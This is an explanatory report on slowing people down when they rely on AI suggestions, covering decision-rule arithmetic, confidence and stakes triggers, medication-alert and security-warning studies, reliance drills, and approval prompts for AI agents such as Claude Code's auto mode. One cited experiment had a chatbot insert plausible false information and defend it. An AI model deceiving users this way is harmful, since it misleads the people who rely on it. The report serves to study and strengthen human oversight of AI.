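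Underestimating the AI's error rate also loses more time than overestimating it. In the same example, a worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses only 7 minutes. Both losses are for AIs that err often enough to need checking.

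The formula also treats each error as a separate event, but one model may serve thousands of people and make the same mistake for all of them. A reviewer who stops to think and notices the first case can prevent the rest, so catching it may be worth far more than *C*. A team can easily switch off a friction it added by mistake, but the harm from removing one by mistake may be permanent. Organisations routinely measure delays, but many missed errors surface later and elsewhere, so an organisation that relies on its own figures will tend to add too little friction.

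The argument for speed is strongest where audits have shown that errors are rare and staff can easily undo them, as with most routine invoices. The argument for safety is stronger where nobody has measured the error rate, or where a mistake is irreversible and affects someone who had no say. A single queue often contains both kinds of case, and uniform friction adds the same 14 seconds to each.

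## Limiting the slowdown to high-risk decisions

Selective friction slows only the decisions that a rule or model, called the trigger, selects. A good trigger keeps most of the benefit of uniform friction while taking a fraction of the time. But any real trigger leaves some errors without an added check, and people may also start to treat unselected cases differently.

### The arithmetic of a trigger

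Suppose staff make 1,000 decisions with an AI that is wrong on 50 of them. A friction adds 14 seconds per decision and cuts overreliance by 15 percentage points, as deciding first did in the timed puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues. It also makes people lose 4% of the AI's correct suggestions, a rough estimate from the same puzzles. A trigger flags 100 of the decisions, including 35 of the 50 that the AI gets wrong. The table assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong suggestion finds the right answer.

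| Where the friction applies | AI errors there | Minutes added | Errors avoided | Minutes per error avoided | Correct suggestions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 50 | 233 | 7.5 | 31 | 38 |
| The 100 flagged cases | 35 | 23 | 5.25 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| The other 900 cases | 15 | 210 | 2.25 | 93 | 35 |

Uniform friction takes about 31 minutes per error avoided, and selective friction takes about 4.4. The improvement is sevenfold because

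gain = share of errors flagged / share of cases flagged

which here is 70% / 10%. A trigger that picked cases at random would have a gain of 1. It would save time only by checking less.

Selective friction leaves 15 errors with no added check. Covering them would take another 210 minutes and avoid 2.25 more errors, or about 93 minutes per error avoided. Uniform friction is therefore better than selective friction only if avoiding an error is worth more than 93 minutes, not just more than 31.

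Which cases trigger friction may matter even more for accuracy than for time. In this example, applying friction to every case loses 38 correct suggestions to avoid 7.5 errors, so it makes the work less accurate as well as slower. Applying it only to flagged cases, where the AI is wrong 35% of the time, avoids about twice as many errors as it causes.

To calculate the gain, a team needs to know how many errors are in the unflagged cases as well as the flagged ones. That takes a fairly large random audit of the unflagged cases. If 900 of them contain 15 errors, a check of 100 would find none nearly a fifth of the time, and the team might wrongly conclude that its trigger catches everything.

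### Choosing a trigger

A stakes trigger flags decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as invoices above a certain amount. It may not find more errors than flagging the same number of decisions at random. Suppose the largest tenth of a finance team's invoices contain a tenth of the AI's errors but 80% of the money. The gain is 1 when measured in errors. If the harm of a mistake is proportional to the invoice amount, the trigger covers 80% of the harm, and the gain is 8. Harm is usually the better measure, but this trigger misses small mistakes that add up, such as an AI approving the same false monthly charge for years.

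Software can often detect whether an action is irreversible more easily than it can judge the stakes. It can tell a payment from a saved draft by the type of action, which makes irreversibility an attractive trigger for forcing functions in work with AI agents. However, people can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time. An analyst can correct a wrong figure in a draft until a client acts on it, and the draft itself doesn't show when that has happened.

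A team can limit the slowdown by using forcing functions only when the model's confidence is low. This targets the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, but it misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence, and the team can't assume that these are rare.

The last option is to use the person's record and slow down mainly those who often accept wrong suggestions. This misses lapses by people who are usually careful. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* describes a suggestion by van der Sijs and colleagues to tailor hospital drug warnings to doctors' experience. They also warned against turning the warnings off for experts, who still make mistakes when they are distracted or forget something.

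Under the decision rule from the previous section, friction is best suited to cases where the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause is highest. A team that can't estimate both could flag a case when the AI's confidence is low or when the action is irreversible. Flagging irreversible actions would catch some of the errors the AI makes with high confidence, which the first condition misses.

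The EU's AI Act also uses the term "high-risk", but applies it to a system's use rather than to individual decisions. A tool that screens job applicants is generally high-risk even when it handles an obvious rejection, while a tool that drafts emails generally isn't, even when an email could lose a major contract. The Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight but doesn't specify which decisions to slow down, so organisations can't use the label to choose among a system's decisions. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The dates that apply may have changed since then.

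### Confident mistakes

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested using an AI's confidence to decide when to slow people down. Participants saw facts about a student, such as past failures and absences, along with an AI's prediction, and judged whether the student would pass a course. In a first experiment with 47 people, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions to create errors that people could plausibly spot. Participants disagreed with 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25.

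The second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving the extra time only when the AI was unsure. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another got the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Two more groups had the same average time, spread evenly in one and at random in the other. Overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9% in all four groups, with no significant difference. People who worked without the AI, with 25 seconds for each case, also scored 61.9%.

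The trigger was probably too weak to do much better. The reported accuracy rates imply that the AI was wrong on 10 of the 20 cases where it was unsure and on 6 of the 20 where it was confident. So the trigger flagged half the cases and 10 of the 16 errors, only 1.25 times as many errors as flagging half the cases at random would be expected to find. A team can calculate this from its AI's past results before adding any friction.

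Even on the flagged errors, extra time alone hardly helped. People who got more time with no reason given answered 37.5% of these cases correctly, about the same as when time was spread evenly or randomly. When they also saw that the AI's confidence was low, they got 43.8% right, a significant improvement but still far below the 61.8% that people got right working alone. No group saw the confidence label without the change in timing, so the label may account for most of the improvement.

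When the AI was confidently wrong, people working alone were right only 29.8% of the time. Unaided performance is a rough ceiling on what forcing can achieve, so longer thinking would not have corrected most of these errors. A trigger that slows people down only when the AI's confidence is low misses such errors, but this is a little less serious because people would have made some of them even if every decision were slowed down.

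But these participants and the AI were judging from mostly the same facts. The AI used seven facts about each student, and the participants saw those seven plus three more. A clerk who knows that a supplier closed last month has a much better chance of catching the mistake when an AI confidently approves that supplier's invoice, if something prompts the clerk to check. The more staff know that the AI doesn't, the more errors they could have caught but will miss if a confidence trigger skips the cases where the AI is confident.

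The AI in this experiment was a simple statistical model that produced a probability for each prediction. A team using a language model would first have to obtain a measure of confidence and then check it against known errors.

### Effects on the cases left alone

The calculation above assumes that people treat unflagged cases as they did before, which may not have been true in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment. People who got extra time on uncertain cases, without being told why, agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups whose time was spread evenly or randomly. The researchers suspect that spending longer on the AI's worst cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

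Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, found a clearer effect of this kind. They had 100 people answer multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, with a button that showed a language model's answer. Everyone first took a short quiz on each topic. In the friction group, people who had outscored the model on a topic had to click a second button to see its answers to that topic's questions. Beside the button was a message with their estimated score, the model's score and a question about whether they really wanted to see its answer.

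Of the 53 people in the friction group, 49 got the extra click for mathematics, 42 for foreign policy, 12 for computer science and none for biology. Requests for the model's answers fell significantly on all four topics, including biology, but accuracy did not change significantly on any.

Collins and colleagues call the drop in biology a spillover effect. They suggest that the messages may have lowered people's opinion of the model in general or raised their opinion of themselves. The friction group guessed that the model would get 55 of 100 biology questions right, and the other group guessed 60. The model got about 90% right, while people in both groups scored 67%. They would have done better if they had asked for its answers more often, but the friction made them ask less often.

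The unchanged accuracy is also weaker support for the friction than it seems. In mathematics, the model was right only about 30% of the time, yet people without the friction scored 67%, so they can't have been following it very often, and there was little overreliance to remove. The experiment shows that a targeted click can reduce requests for help, but not that it stops people from accepting the model's errors.

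The trigger was rough because it relied on five quiz questions per topic. Where the model scored 30%, two correct answers were enough to beat it. Someone guessing at random among four options would get at least two right about 37% of the time, and would then see a message that they were better than the model. Collins and colleagues also warn that if measured expertise differs between social groups, a trigger based on it will make some groups work harder for the same help.

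In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, an intermittent design increased reliance on the AI when there was no timer. People in the mixed condition got each puzzle at random with the AI's answer shown first, with a rule that they decide before seeing it, or with no AI. When the AI's answer came first, they accepted more bad recommendations than people who always saw it first. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people rely more on help they get only some of the time. It did not appear under time pressure, when people were already relying heavily on the AI.

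Without timers, people in the mixed condition accepted 50% of bad recommendations overall, compared with 41% for people who always saw the AI's answer first. If slowing people down only on flagged cases raised overreliance by the same 9 points on the 900 unflagged ones, they would accept another 1.35 of the 15 errors there. That would cancel about a quarter of the benefit from the flagged cases. A real trigger might raise overreliance less, because the mixed condition also withheld the AI entirely on a third of the puzzles, which may be why its answers seemed scarce.

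Switching between designs also seemed to increase the time friction added. With timers, people in the mixed condition took 66 seconds when they had to decide first and 43 when they saw the AI's answer first, a gap of 23 seconds, compared with 14 between groups that always used one design. At 23 seconds per flagged case, selective friction in the 1,000-case example would take 7.3 minutes per error avoided instead of 4.4, which is still much less than uniform friction would take.

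Results from these experiments conflict on whether selective friction makes people trust the AI more or less on the remaining cases. The message may explain some of the difference, since Collins and colleagues told people the model was worse than they were, while people doing the puzzles got no reason for the changes. A team running a trial should also record how often people accept right and wrong suggestions on unflagged cases, because data from flagged cases alone wouldn't show either kind of spillover.

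### Adapting to the person

Swaroop and colleagues also explored a trigger based on both the person and the case. They divided participants into two equal groups according to how often they accepted bad recommendations. People's behaviour in the first half of a session predicted their group in the second half.

In the timed mixed condition, the heavier overreliers' accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% when they saw the AI's answer first and 70% when they had to decide first. On easy puzzles, deciding first made them slower but not much more accurate. The other group scored about the same with either design. This suggests requiring people to decide first only when they tend to overrely on the AI and the case is hard.

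The idea is promising, but the analysis was exploratory, and that condition probably had only about two dozen overreliers. The researchers also knew which puzzles were hard because they had designed them. To identify overreliers, an employer would have to know which of the AI's suggestions were wrong, by auditing them or planting errors. A questionnaire would not be enough, because none of the personality traits the researchers measured significantly predicted overreliance.

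The trust-based pauses that improved people's decisions in *Adjust for Trust* can be triggered in one case and not the next. A system that relies on a person's past record can't adjust in this way when a usually careful person is tired one afternoon.

Software can also learn from data which kind of help to give. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) recorded 142 people choosing exercise plans for fictional characters with different kinds of AI help. They then used an algorithm to find which kind led to the best answers in each situation. The options were a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, advice on request, or no help.

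The researchers tested the resulting policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people were more accurate with the policies trained for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75% of the answers right with such a policy, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people working alone. Policies trained to help people learn did less well. They significantly outperformed the accuracy policies only in the first experiment, and only for people with a low need for cognition.

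However, the accuracy policies used information that no real trigger has, namely whether the AI was actually right, and they worked mostly by withholding its advice when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Each question had only two options, so a system that could detect the AI's errors could have recommended the other option instead. The results therefore show how much a perfect trigger could achieve and don't establish how well a confidence score would work.

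The recordings are also evidence that some people in the meal study never pressed the button for advice. When advice was available only on request, people with a low need for cognition opened it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those with a high need.

### Medication alerts as a field test

Hospitals have used selective friction for decades. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact badly with one the patient already takes, the ordering software can show a warning. These alerts prompt doctors to reconsider their own decisions rather than an AI's suggestions, but they show how such triggers work in busy workplaces over months and years.

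*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres whose software checked for the same interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Over a year and 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered site and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

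The 100% compliance with the most severe alerts at the tiered site is little evidence of whether doctors were paying attention, because the site used hard stops for those alerts, which block an order until the doctor takes a required step. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes such a system in outpatient clinics, where doctors had to discontinue one of the two drugs before they could go on. The comparison for moderately severe alerts is more informative. Compliance with these was also higher at the tiered site, at 29% compared with 10% at the other. That difference may partly reflect other differences between the two hospitals, and higher compliance does not necessarily mean better health for patients.

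The outpatient system shows how many interruptions can be avoided by sorting alerts into tiers. Of its 16,603 alerts in a year, 77% only displayed information on the screen. Another 23% required the doctor to change the order or give a reason for keeping it, and 0.4% were hard stops. Doctors accepted 46% of the alerts in the middle tier.

Removing the less severe alerts has worked less well. A hospital in Baltimore did this in 2014, and *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after. Among orders that set off a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461. The share that doctors accepted rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%, and the number they accepted fell from 398 to 175.

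If accepted alerts are a fair sign of useful ones, the new trigger kept 23% of all alerts and 44% of the useful ones, making an alert about 1.9 times as likely to be useful as before. That is better than cutting alerts at random but far below the sevenfold gain in the example, and the hospital lost more than half of the useful alerts. Doctors did not pay more attention to other warnings either. They accepted the same share of duplicate-drug alerts as before and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts.

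Severity is a weak trigger partly because it describes the drugs, not the patient. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that the companies supplying interaction databases rate generic situations because they don't have the clinical details of each case. At one large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts rated "very severe". According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, some of the false alarms arose because the software ignored patients' own test results. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half the alerts, so it would have been sensible to check that rule first.

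Even an accurate alert may be redundant. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert wasn't relevant. An office trigger that flags every large payment would also be redundant if a manager had already approved most of them by phone.

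### When a hard stop delays the right decision

Designers may be tempted to make the friction as strong as possible for high-risk decisions. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop with almost 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The stop was an alert for orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes warfarin more likely to cause bleeding. The alert called the combination "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To override it, clinicians had to call the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk, as they had before the trial.

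The alert was very effective at changing orders. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% of equivalent orders in the control group, though the effect weakened after the first three months. But four patients had their treatment delayed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin one day and three days late.

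The university's ethics board stopped the trial early. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without it. The patients' records showed no harm from the delays. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, later reported that they were using calls from pharmacists instead of the alert.

The 194 alerts in the intervention group concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 of these patients had treatment delayed. The researchers had not established how much bleeding the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm. When the stakes are high, wrongly blocking a decision can also do serious harm. A trigger that selects the patients most at risk from a dangerous combination may also select those most at risk from a delay.

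A less forceful design might have kept much of the benefit. The outpatient clinics in Paterno's 2006 study put a common form of the same drug combination in their middle tier, where doctors could go ahead if they gave a reason. Doctors still accepted 93 of the 208 alerts (45%), though the comparison with 57% is loose because the settings and definitions of success differ. Asking for a reason makes a doctor consider the patient without delaying treatment for a phone call. For urgent decisions, a team should try asking for a reason before it tries a hard stop, and measure delayed treatment or missed deadlines as carefully as avoided errors.

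## Checking that the friction still works

Most of the experiments described so far lasted under an hour, but an employer may keep a friction in place for years. Over that time, habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt that people see repeatedly, could eliminate the benefit. The best long-run evidence comes from computer security warnings and medication alerts, which both predate AI assistants.

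### How quickly warnings wear off

Attention to a warning can drop almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings, and activity in the visual processing centres fell sharply after only the second viewing. This doesn't necessarily make decisions worse, because someone may recognise a warning and obey it without rereading it.

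Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, found that decisions get worse when people see the same warning repeatedly. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app with one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning refused only 55%.

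Each student saw about 71 warnings in all, or fewer than five a day. Someone who reviews AI suggestions for a living could see that many prompts in a morning.

Varying the warning's appearance and giving students a break from it both slowed the decline. Students who saw its colours, symbols or animation keep changing still refused 76% of risky apps at the end. In the researchers' statistical model, a break of a day or more offset roughly the effect of 29 earlier warnings, though that estimate is imprecise and the recovery was only partial.

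Habituation may not be the whole explanation. Students who installed a risky app suffered no harm, so they may have learned to treat the warnings as false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the students whose warnings kept changing also suffered no harm, and they stayed more careful. Designers should still take the false-alarm explanation seriously. If an AI is right 97% of the time, a prompt on every suggestion is a false alarm 97 times in 100, however its appearance varies.

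Warnings don't inevitably stop working, though. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed over 25 million warnings from ordinary browsing in Firefox and Chrome. People clicked through only 9% to 23% of the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost never false alarms. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's security certificate warnings and 70% of Chrome's. Many certificate warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured sites. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, while Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gap between the browsers this explained.

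Chrome's most common certificate warning was also the one people dismissed most often and fastest. They clicked through 82% of these warnings, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a much rarer problem, they clicked through 57% of warnings, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt attribute the difference in speed to warning fatigue. They compared types of warning and did not follow individuals, so other differences between the types could have contributed.

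Extra clicks did not seem to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's at least as often.

A prompt seems more likely to keep working after many repetitions if people have to interact with its important text than if it only delays them. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly and then changed part of its text. With an ordinary pop-up, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third after heavy repetition. Repetition also weakened some designs that delayed people before they could dismiss the pop-up, but it didn't weaken the two designs that made people interact with the text that changed.

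This suggests tying a forcing function to a detail that differs from case to case. A clerk can answer "Are you sure?" the same way for every invoice. If the clerk has to enter the last four digits of the supplier's bank account from the signed contract, the answer is different each time and a fraudulent account number would stand out. Someone could still copy the digits without thinking, and the results of a pop-up experiment may not hold over months of office work, so a team would need to check that the effect lasts.

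### Override rates and approval rates

A high override rate for medication alerts can look alarming even when many of the overrides are appropriate. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Clinical experts who examined the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Often the doctor planned to monitor the patient, or the patient had already taken the drugs together without trouble.

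*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors and other prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts. The researchers examined eight random overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They considered 68% of these overrides appropriate. The other 32% exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The override rate alone would not have shown how many overrides were appropriate.

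Approval rates for AI suggestions have the same weakness. A perfect reviewer of an AI that is right 97% of the time approves 97% of its suggestions, so a high approval rate is not evidence of rubber-stamping. A rate of exactly 97% is not evidence of care either. Suppose three clerks each review 1,000 invoices, 30 of which the AI got wrong, and each rejects 30 suggestions.

| How the clerk chooses what to reject | Approval rate | Errors caught | Correct suggestions rejected |
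|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every invoice and is always right | 97% | 30 | 0 |
| Checks carelessly | 97% | 15 | 15 |
| Picks at random | 97% | About 1 | About 29 |

A fourth clerk who approves everything has a rate of 100%, only three points higher. Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If approvals rise from 95% to 98%, the AI may have improved, staff may have stopped rejecting good suggestions, or they may have stopped checking. To tell these explanations apart, a team needs some cases where it already knows the right answer.

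### Keeping a comparison group

Monitoring starts with a comparison group of randomly chosen reviewers who work without the friction. Suppose reviewers with the friction catch 40% of errors at launch and 30% six months later. If the comparison group has stayed at 25%, the benefit has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 5. If the comparison group has fallen from 25% to 15%, the benefit is still 15 points, and something else has made errors harder to catch, such as a new model that makes subtler mistakes.

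It's better to assign friction by person than by case, because friction on some cases can change how the same person treats the rest, as Collins and colleagues found. In high-risk work, managers may feel they can't leave anyone unprotected. The ethics board in the Pennsylvania warfarin trial felt this way before the alert turned out to delay treatment. If a team can't accept a group with no friction, it can give the comparison group a lighter version, such as asking for a reason instead of blocking the action.

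The alert in that trial lost some of its effect after three months, so a single check soon after launch is not enough. A reasonable schedule would be to measure at launch, after three months and then twice a year, and again whenever the AI model changes.

### Reliance drills

In a reliance drill, a team plants a known error in a reviewer's normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues propose such drills for people who oversee AI agents and call the planted errors canaries. They argue that a missed canary is direct evidence of degraded judgment. They don't report catch rates, so a team has to establish its own baseline.

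The drills should reuse real AI mistakes found in past audits, since obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are. Drills should also be rare, because a higher error rate might make reviewers unusually alert. If an AI is wrong on 3% of cases, drills in another 1% raise the error rate that reviewers see by a third. Both groups should get the same mix of drills. The team should have someone recheck a random sample of rejected suggestions, since reviewers can catch more drills by rejecting more of everything.

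To measure how often reviewers catch errors, a team needs more drills than it might expect. If reviewers catch the planted error in 15 of 100 drills, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 9% to 23%. With 400 drills and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to between 12% and 19%.

Comparing two groups takes even more drills. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 15% and 30%, a team needs about 120 drills in each group. To detect a difference between 15% and 20%, it needs about 900 in each. These figures are for independent drills. If a few reviewers do most of the drills, the results are less certain, because one careless person can shift the average.

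If 1% of cases are drills, a department that handles 1,000 cases a day can run 100 drills in two weeks. A team that handles 50 a day would need 200 working days. The smaller team could pool its results with other teams that use the same tool, or test reviewers on a batch of old cases, though people may try harder when they know it's a test.

Drill results are very weak evidence about individuals. Someone who catches 15% of errors has a 44% chance of missing five drills in a row. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed drill could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. That might suit a team that normally catches nearly everything. Where people catch only 15% of errors, 85% of drills would trigger one of these responses, so it is more sensible to change the system.

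### What drills cost

If preparing a planted error takes ten minutes and reviewing it takes two, 100 drills take 20 hours and 800 take 160. A small team could easily spend more time measuring a friction than the friction takes. Reusing errors with different reviewers saves preparation time, as long as the reviewers don't warn each other.

The worst outcome of a drill is that someone acts on the planted error. If a clerk approves a planted false invoice and no safeguard stops the payment, the test has caused the loss it was meant to prevent. Drills are therefore suitable only where the team can hold a case between approval and action. They are unsuitable for live prescriptions and for commands that take effect immediately, where testing on old cases or a copy of the system is safer.

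Drills can also damage trust. Reviewers who keep finding planted errors may conclude that the AI is worse than it is and reject more good advice. Others may assume a real error is a test and not report it. It seems best to tell staff in advance that drills happen and roughly how often, and to reveal each planted error soon after the reviewer's decision. That feedback may also be useful, since people in Shaw and Nave's experiment rejected more wrong answers when they got feedback and bonuses.

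Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are rewarded for it. A clerk whose bonus depends on catching drills has reason to reject anything slightly odd. Reporting results only for whole groups would reduce both problems.

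### Signs in the logs

Checking logs takes less work than running drills and can give earlier warning, but logs need careful interpretation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the AI's work is more complex. Either could mean that reviewers are paying less attention. But reviews can also get shorter as reviewers gain practice, or longer because the cases are harder. Impossibly short times are more informative, since nobody can read a 400-word draft in five seconds.

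The delay can also shrink because people have learned to get past the question with a token answer. A manager who tracks only the delay will then think the design is improving.

Where a friction requires a written answer, the team should count how many answers are empty, identical to the person's earlier ones or pasted from the AI's text, as some were in Chen and Gero's study. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi Arabian hospitals, staff overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and for 37.7% they gave no reason. Inpatients set off more than three alerts for every drug ordered, so it isn't surprising that staff often gave no reason. A stock answer such as "will monitor" can still be true, and the hospital can check whether a doctor who often writes it then ordered the blood tests.

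Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity. They gave 77 people a chatbot with plausible false information planted in its answers. Participants used it to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers then measured how much the false information affected the participants' final work.

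In the trip-planning task, people who relied on the chatbot too much typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute. They often pasted whole paragraphs and left the text unchanged. People who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. When ranking equipment, some people who overrelied went back to the chatbot before placing each item, while more careful people read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. Some people also began the summary or the trip plan by reading through the task page, but this never happened in the groups with high overreliance.

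Another pattern is harder to spot because it looks like diligence. Some participants paused, doubted the chatbot and asked it follow-up questions, such as why salt tablets were useful, but still accepted its false answers. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, but that measure could count these exchanges as careful checking. A team should therefore count how often people open an independent source separately from how often they question the AI. However, the pattern came from only nine people, and the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, whereas a current model might admit them.

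None of these signs is reliable enough to identify a careless person. Each appeared in only one or two of the three tasks, and the 15-minute limit may have made people rush. Liu, Zhou and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. For now, a team could use these signs to decide which kinds of work to audit first.

### When to redesign, narrow or remove it

A team should decide before launch how much benefit would justify keeping the friction. The finance team's friction takes about 26 seconds per invoice in all. If the AI is wrong on 2% of invoices and a missed error creates five hours of work, the friction has to raise the catch rate by at least 7 percentage points to save as much time as it takes.

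Suppose the team runs 400 drills in each group. At launch, reviewers catch 30% with the friction and 15% without it. The benefit is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 21, so the friction is clearly worth keeping. Six months later, they catch 20% with it and still 15% without it. The benefit is now 5 points, with an interval from about 0 to 10. The friction may or may not still be worth keeping, but its effect has almost certainly weakened. Harder drills are ruled out as the reason because the catch rate without the friction hasn't changed.

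| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above the break-even point | Keep the friction and measure again on schedule |
| The benefit has fallen and the interval includes the break-even point, or many answers are empty or copied | Redesign it, for example by asking about details that differ from case to case |
| The friction pays on some kinds of case but not others | Narrow it to the cases where it pays |
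| The whole interval is below the break-even point, even after a redesign | Remove it |

If the interval includes the break-even point but the benefit hasn't fallen, the team needs more drills before it changes anything. Before limiting the friction to certain cases, it should run new drills on those cases, because a team that divides its results into enough categories will find one that looks good by chance. Limiting the friction also means fewer prompts, which may slow habituation in the cases that still have them.

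The break-even point moves with the AI's error rate, so the team should recalculate it at each round of drills. A team that has set a maximum rate of missed errors can't just remove a friction that has stopped working. If reviewers catch only 15% of the AI's errors, the other 85% get through, and the team needs a second reviewer, an automatic check or a narrower job for the AI.

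## Friction when the work is delegated to AI agents

Researchers have mostly tested forcing functions on single suggestions, such as a diagnosis or a healthier ingredient. An AI agent carries out a whole task in many steps, often with access to files, email or servers, and may ask for permission along the way. One request to fix a program can lead to dozens of approval prompts. The agent waits until the person answers each one, and that person may be supervising several other agents.

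### What waiting costs

A clerk who thinks for 14 seconds longer about an invoice delays it by 14 seconds. When an agent has to wait for a person's decision, the delay also includes the time it takes someone to notice the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at Nuro that work overnight and have finished code ready for review by morning. If one of them had to ask for permission at 1 a.m., a five-second decision could hold it up until someone arrived at work.

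Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, employees' agents were working about six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. The share of sessions that employees devoted to "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents, rose from 10% to 22%.

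Much of the waiting in these sessions was probably for something other than approval prompts, such as reading what an agent had produced and deciding what it should do next. By August, Anthropic's staff were already using its coding agent in an automatic mode that removes most of those prompts. Removing all the waiting might make the sessions five times as fast, but abolishing approval prompts would leave this other bottleneck in place.

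It isn't clear how much it matters when agents wait for people. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent draws no salary, but the delay matters when somebody needs the result or has to drop other work to answer the agent.

The supervisor's time is scarcer than the agent's. Suppose an agent works for *m* minutes between prompts and a person takes *r* minutes to deal with each one. An hour of the person's attention then supports at most *m*/*r* hours of agent work. If the agent prompts after every five minutes of work and each answer takes half a minute, the limit is ten hours. If a forcing question raises the answer time to two minutes, the limit falls to two and a half hours, so a fully occupied supervisor would get a quarter as much done. But if the agent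 prompted only after every twenty minutes of work, the person could spend two minutes on each answer and still support ten hours of work.

### What happened with approval prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to require the user's approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In this mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

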